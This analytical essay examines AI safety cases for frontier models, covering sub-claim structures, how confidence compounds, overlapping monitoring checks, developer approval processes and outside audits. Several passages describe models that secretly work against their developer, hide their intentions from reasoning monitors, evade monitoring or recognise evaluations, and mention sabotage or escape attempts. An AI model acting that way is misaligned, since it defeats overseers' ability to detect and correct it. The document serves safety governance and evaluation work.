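| 1. Even without refusals, the model adds little to what novices can do | Uplift trial; tests of a copy altered to be as dangerous as possible | Someone finds a better way to use the model | May hold at first, but must hold for as long as copies circulate |
| 2. Refusals and filters stop nearly all trained people who seek dangerous help | Attacks by experts | A new attack gets past both | Fails, because anyone can remove both |
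| 3. Staff notice the few who get through before they can build anything | Drills with staged misuse | An attacker spreads questions over many accounts | Fails, because nobody monitors private copies |
| 4. The developer can cut off access in time | Timed shutdown drills | The shutdown system fails | Fails, because the developer cannot recall copies |
| 5. Nobody outside the company obtains the weights | Break-in attempts by hired security testers | An employee leaks them | Fails by definition |

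The safety case's top claim requires an answer for both novices and trained people. The uplift trial covers novices and the expert attacks cover trained people, so the developer doesn't need to average their results, which couldn't be done sensibly anyway.

If the developer publishes the weights, only the first sub-claim can still hold, and it covers only novices. The case then gives no assurance about what trained biologists could do. More expert attacks or faster shutdown drills would not help, because they support sub-claims that no longer hold. The developer would need a new argument that even an altered copy of the model would give trained people little extra help, and in this example its own tests suggest otherwise.

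### How much confidence the parts add up to

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. If they are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the developer doesn't know how they depend on each other, it can add the five 5% chances of error. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is then at most 25%, so its confidence in the whole argument is at least 75%. It would be exactly 75% if no two sub-claims could be false together, and 95% if all five could only be false together.

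Confidence in an argument falls as it depends on more sub-claims. With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, confidence that all of them hold is 36% if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. To guarantee 95% confidence in an argument with five sub-claims, the developer would need 99% confidence in each. The remaining doubt is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of an attack. As Ord and colleagues pointed out, the risk if the argument fails needs a separate estimate.

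Every extra sub-claim that has to be true lowers confidence in a safety case, while an extra safeguard or check can raise it. As with redundant software, an extra check helps less if it shares a weakness with the others. Suppose that tests, monitoring of internal use and a review of training records each miss 10% of models that secretly work against their developer. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss 0.1% of these models. But if all three rely on the model's written reasoning, and 5% of these models keep their intentions out of it, all three will miss just over 5%, about 50 times as many.

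A fourth check of the same reasoning could not bring the figure below 5%. A check of the model's internal signals that catches only half of the models the other checks miss would bring it down to about 2.5%. A developer with money for one more check should therefore choose one that fails for different reasons, even if it is less accurate by itself.

According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, though he thinks it can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

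OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI argues that they are stronger together. This is plausible where their weaknesses differ, since a model's ability to recognise a test should matter less when the evidence comes from real use. OpenAI also found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests may be more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often they will misbehave.

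### What developers promise and who can refuse

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

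The guidelines include written dissents, in which people set out in advance how a run might go wrong. They also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't concentrated at one level of management. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

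The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training environments off the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. At public release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by outsiders.

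OpenAI reports that a new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. A developer could cite such a system as evidence for the fourth sub-claim in the example, but OpenAI's figure applies to research work, not to the public service.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to the November account, the advisory group may review decisions at each stage, but the account doesn't describe this review as mandatory. Everyone who can refuse approval currently belongs to the company or its board, though OpenAI is rewriting the framework and these roles may change.

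OpenAI's leaders have also proposed an industry-wide rule that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that Anthropic's April 2026 policy promises public risk reports with as few redactions as possible and private versions for outside reviewers. For Claude Mythos Preview, the public could read a technical report, a risk assessment and two outside evaluations, one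 by AISI. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure available. A reviewer with a private copy can judge more of the evidence than the public can, but the copy does not give the reviewer power to block a release.

### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

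Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to deploy, and tend to argue that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem in it. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking that engines can withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly mainly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development. If AI developers leave out these methods, the success of safety cases in aviation is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

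David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, wants a similar change. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but Robinson objects that the company relies on fixing problems after they emerge.

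Feakins and colleagues also found that one published template gives evidence that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They object to writing a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's September guidelines meet the first criticism better than most earlier proposals because they start during training, but a case that stops before deployment is still incomplete.

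They most want to avoid "paper safety", a document used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Even an imperfect safety case can be useful because it exposes assumptions. For example, a critic who reads that OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss relied on its rating of o3 can question the o3 rating, whereas a holistic judgement would give them nothing to test. The York criticism is consistent with this, since it calls for better safety cases, not fewer. However, exposing an assumption does little good unless somebody independent of the launch team reads the document and can get the decision changed. A team that wants to launch may also list only the defeaters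 it can answer.

One proposed remedy is a second document, called a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that British defence authorities reviewed and rejected this idea, and that its inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them. OpenAI's written dissents could serve some of the same purpose within a single safety case, provided the people who write them can criticise a run without risking their careers.

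### Judging evidence that outsiders cannot rerun

When a developer withholds its test questions or its model, outsiders can still check parts of the evidence if the developer prepares for it. Registering a forecast before launch, as OpenAI did with its forecasts of misbehaviour rates, prevents the developer from quietly changing its prediction afterwards. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that nobody can edit them before an investigation. For secret test questions, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but it wouldn't match the file if anyone changed them.

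An outside reviewer can also repeat part of the work. Suppose a developer grades a large set of transcripts and gets 1 in 20 wrong. A reviewer who regrades 50 of them at random has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one mistake. If the developer gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong, the chance is about 5%. Regrading a small sample can therefore reveal careless grading, but it will probably miss the rare errors that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. It reveals even less if the developer chooses the 50 transcripts.

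More extensive checks require confidential access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had outsiders run tests and review its methods, and outside subject experts probe its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with some of its internal models, code, training data and monitoring systems.

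The terms of Apollo's review of OpenAI affect how much the public will learn. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its report, and readers would then at least know that something was missing. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

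OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but critics say the agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluation groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

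Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and the researchers warned that this could discourage colleagues from discussing risks openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

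Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for what a developer may claim when access is limited. They wrote it for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not for release decisions, but it would suit a safety case too. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope and the materials needed to check it. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
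|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using published prompts, code and grading rules | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

If approved reviewers read 200 transcripts and find no complete weapon protocol, the developer can report that result, but it needs more evidence to claim that its model poses little biological risk. The same rule would apply to OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text, which the company proposes as a basis for capability limits. InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them, so they would count only as background until a reviewer could run the code.

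Secrecy might prevent a developer from relying on its most relevant evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of help with weapons as an example of the restricted tier. But government specialists with security clearance already handle such material, and few tests should be too dangerous for any of them to see. A developer that cannot show a test to anyone would be asking the public to accept an irreversible release on its word alone.

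*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how far an audit can be trusted. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second, which it says the leading companies should reach soon, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a developer cannot currently offer an audit that rules out such deception.

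An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they call for other ways to pay for audits. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment, for example, looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. There are also too few auditors, and training more of them quickly could lower the quality of their work.

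Audits can also take longer than the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, while Apollo's work alone will take four months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture periodically, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and review major releases and serious incidents as they occur. They also want a finding to expire as soon as one of its main assumptions stops being true. A developer can restrict a hosted model until auditors have looked again, but it can't do this once the weights are public, so it has more reason to wait for a full audit before publishing them.
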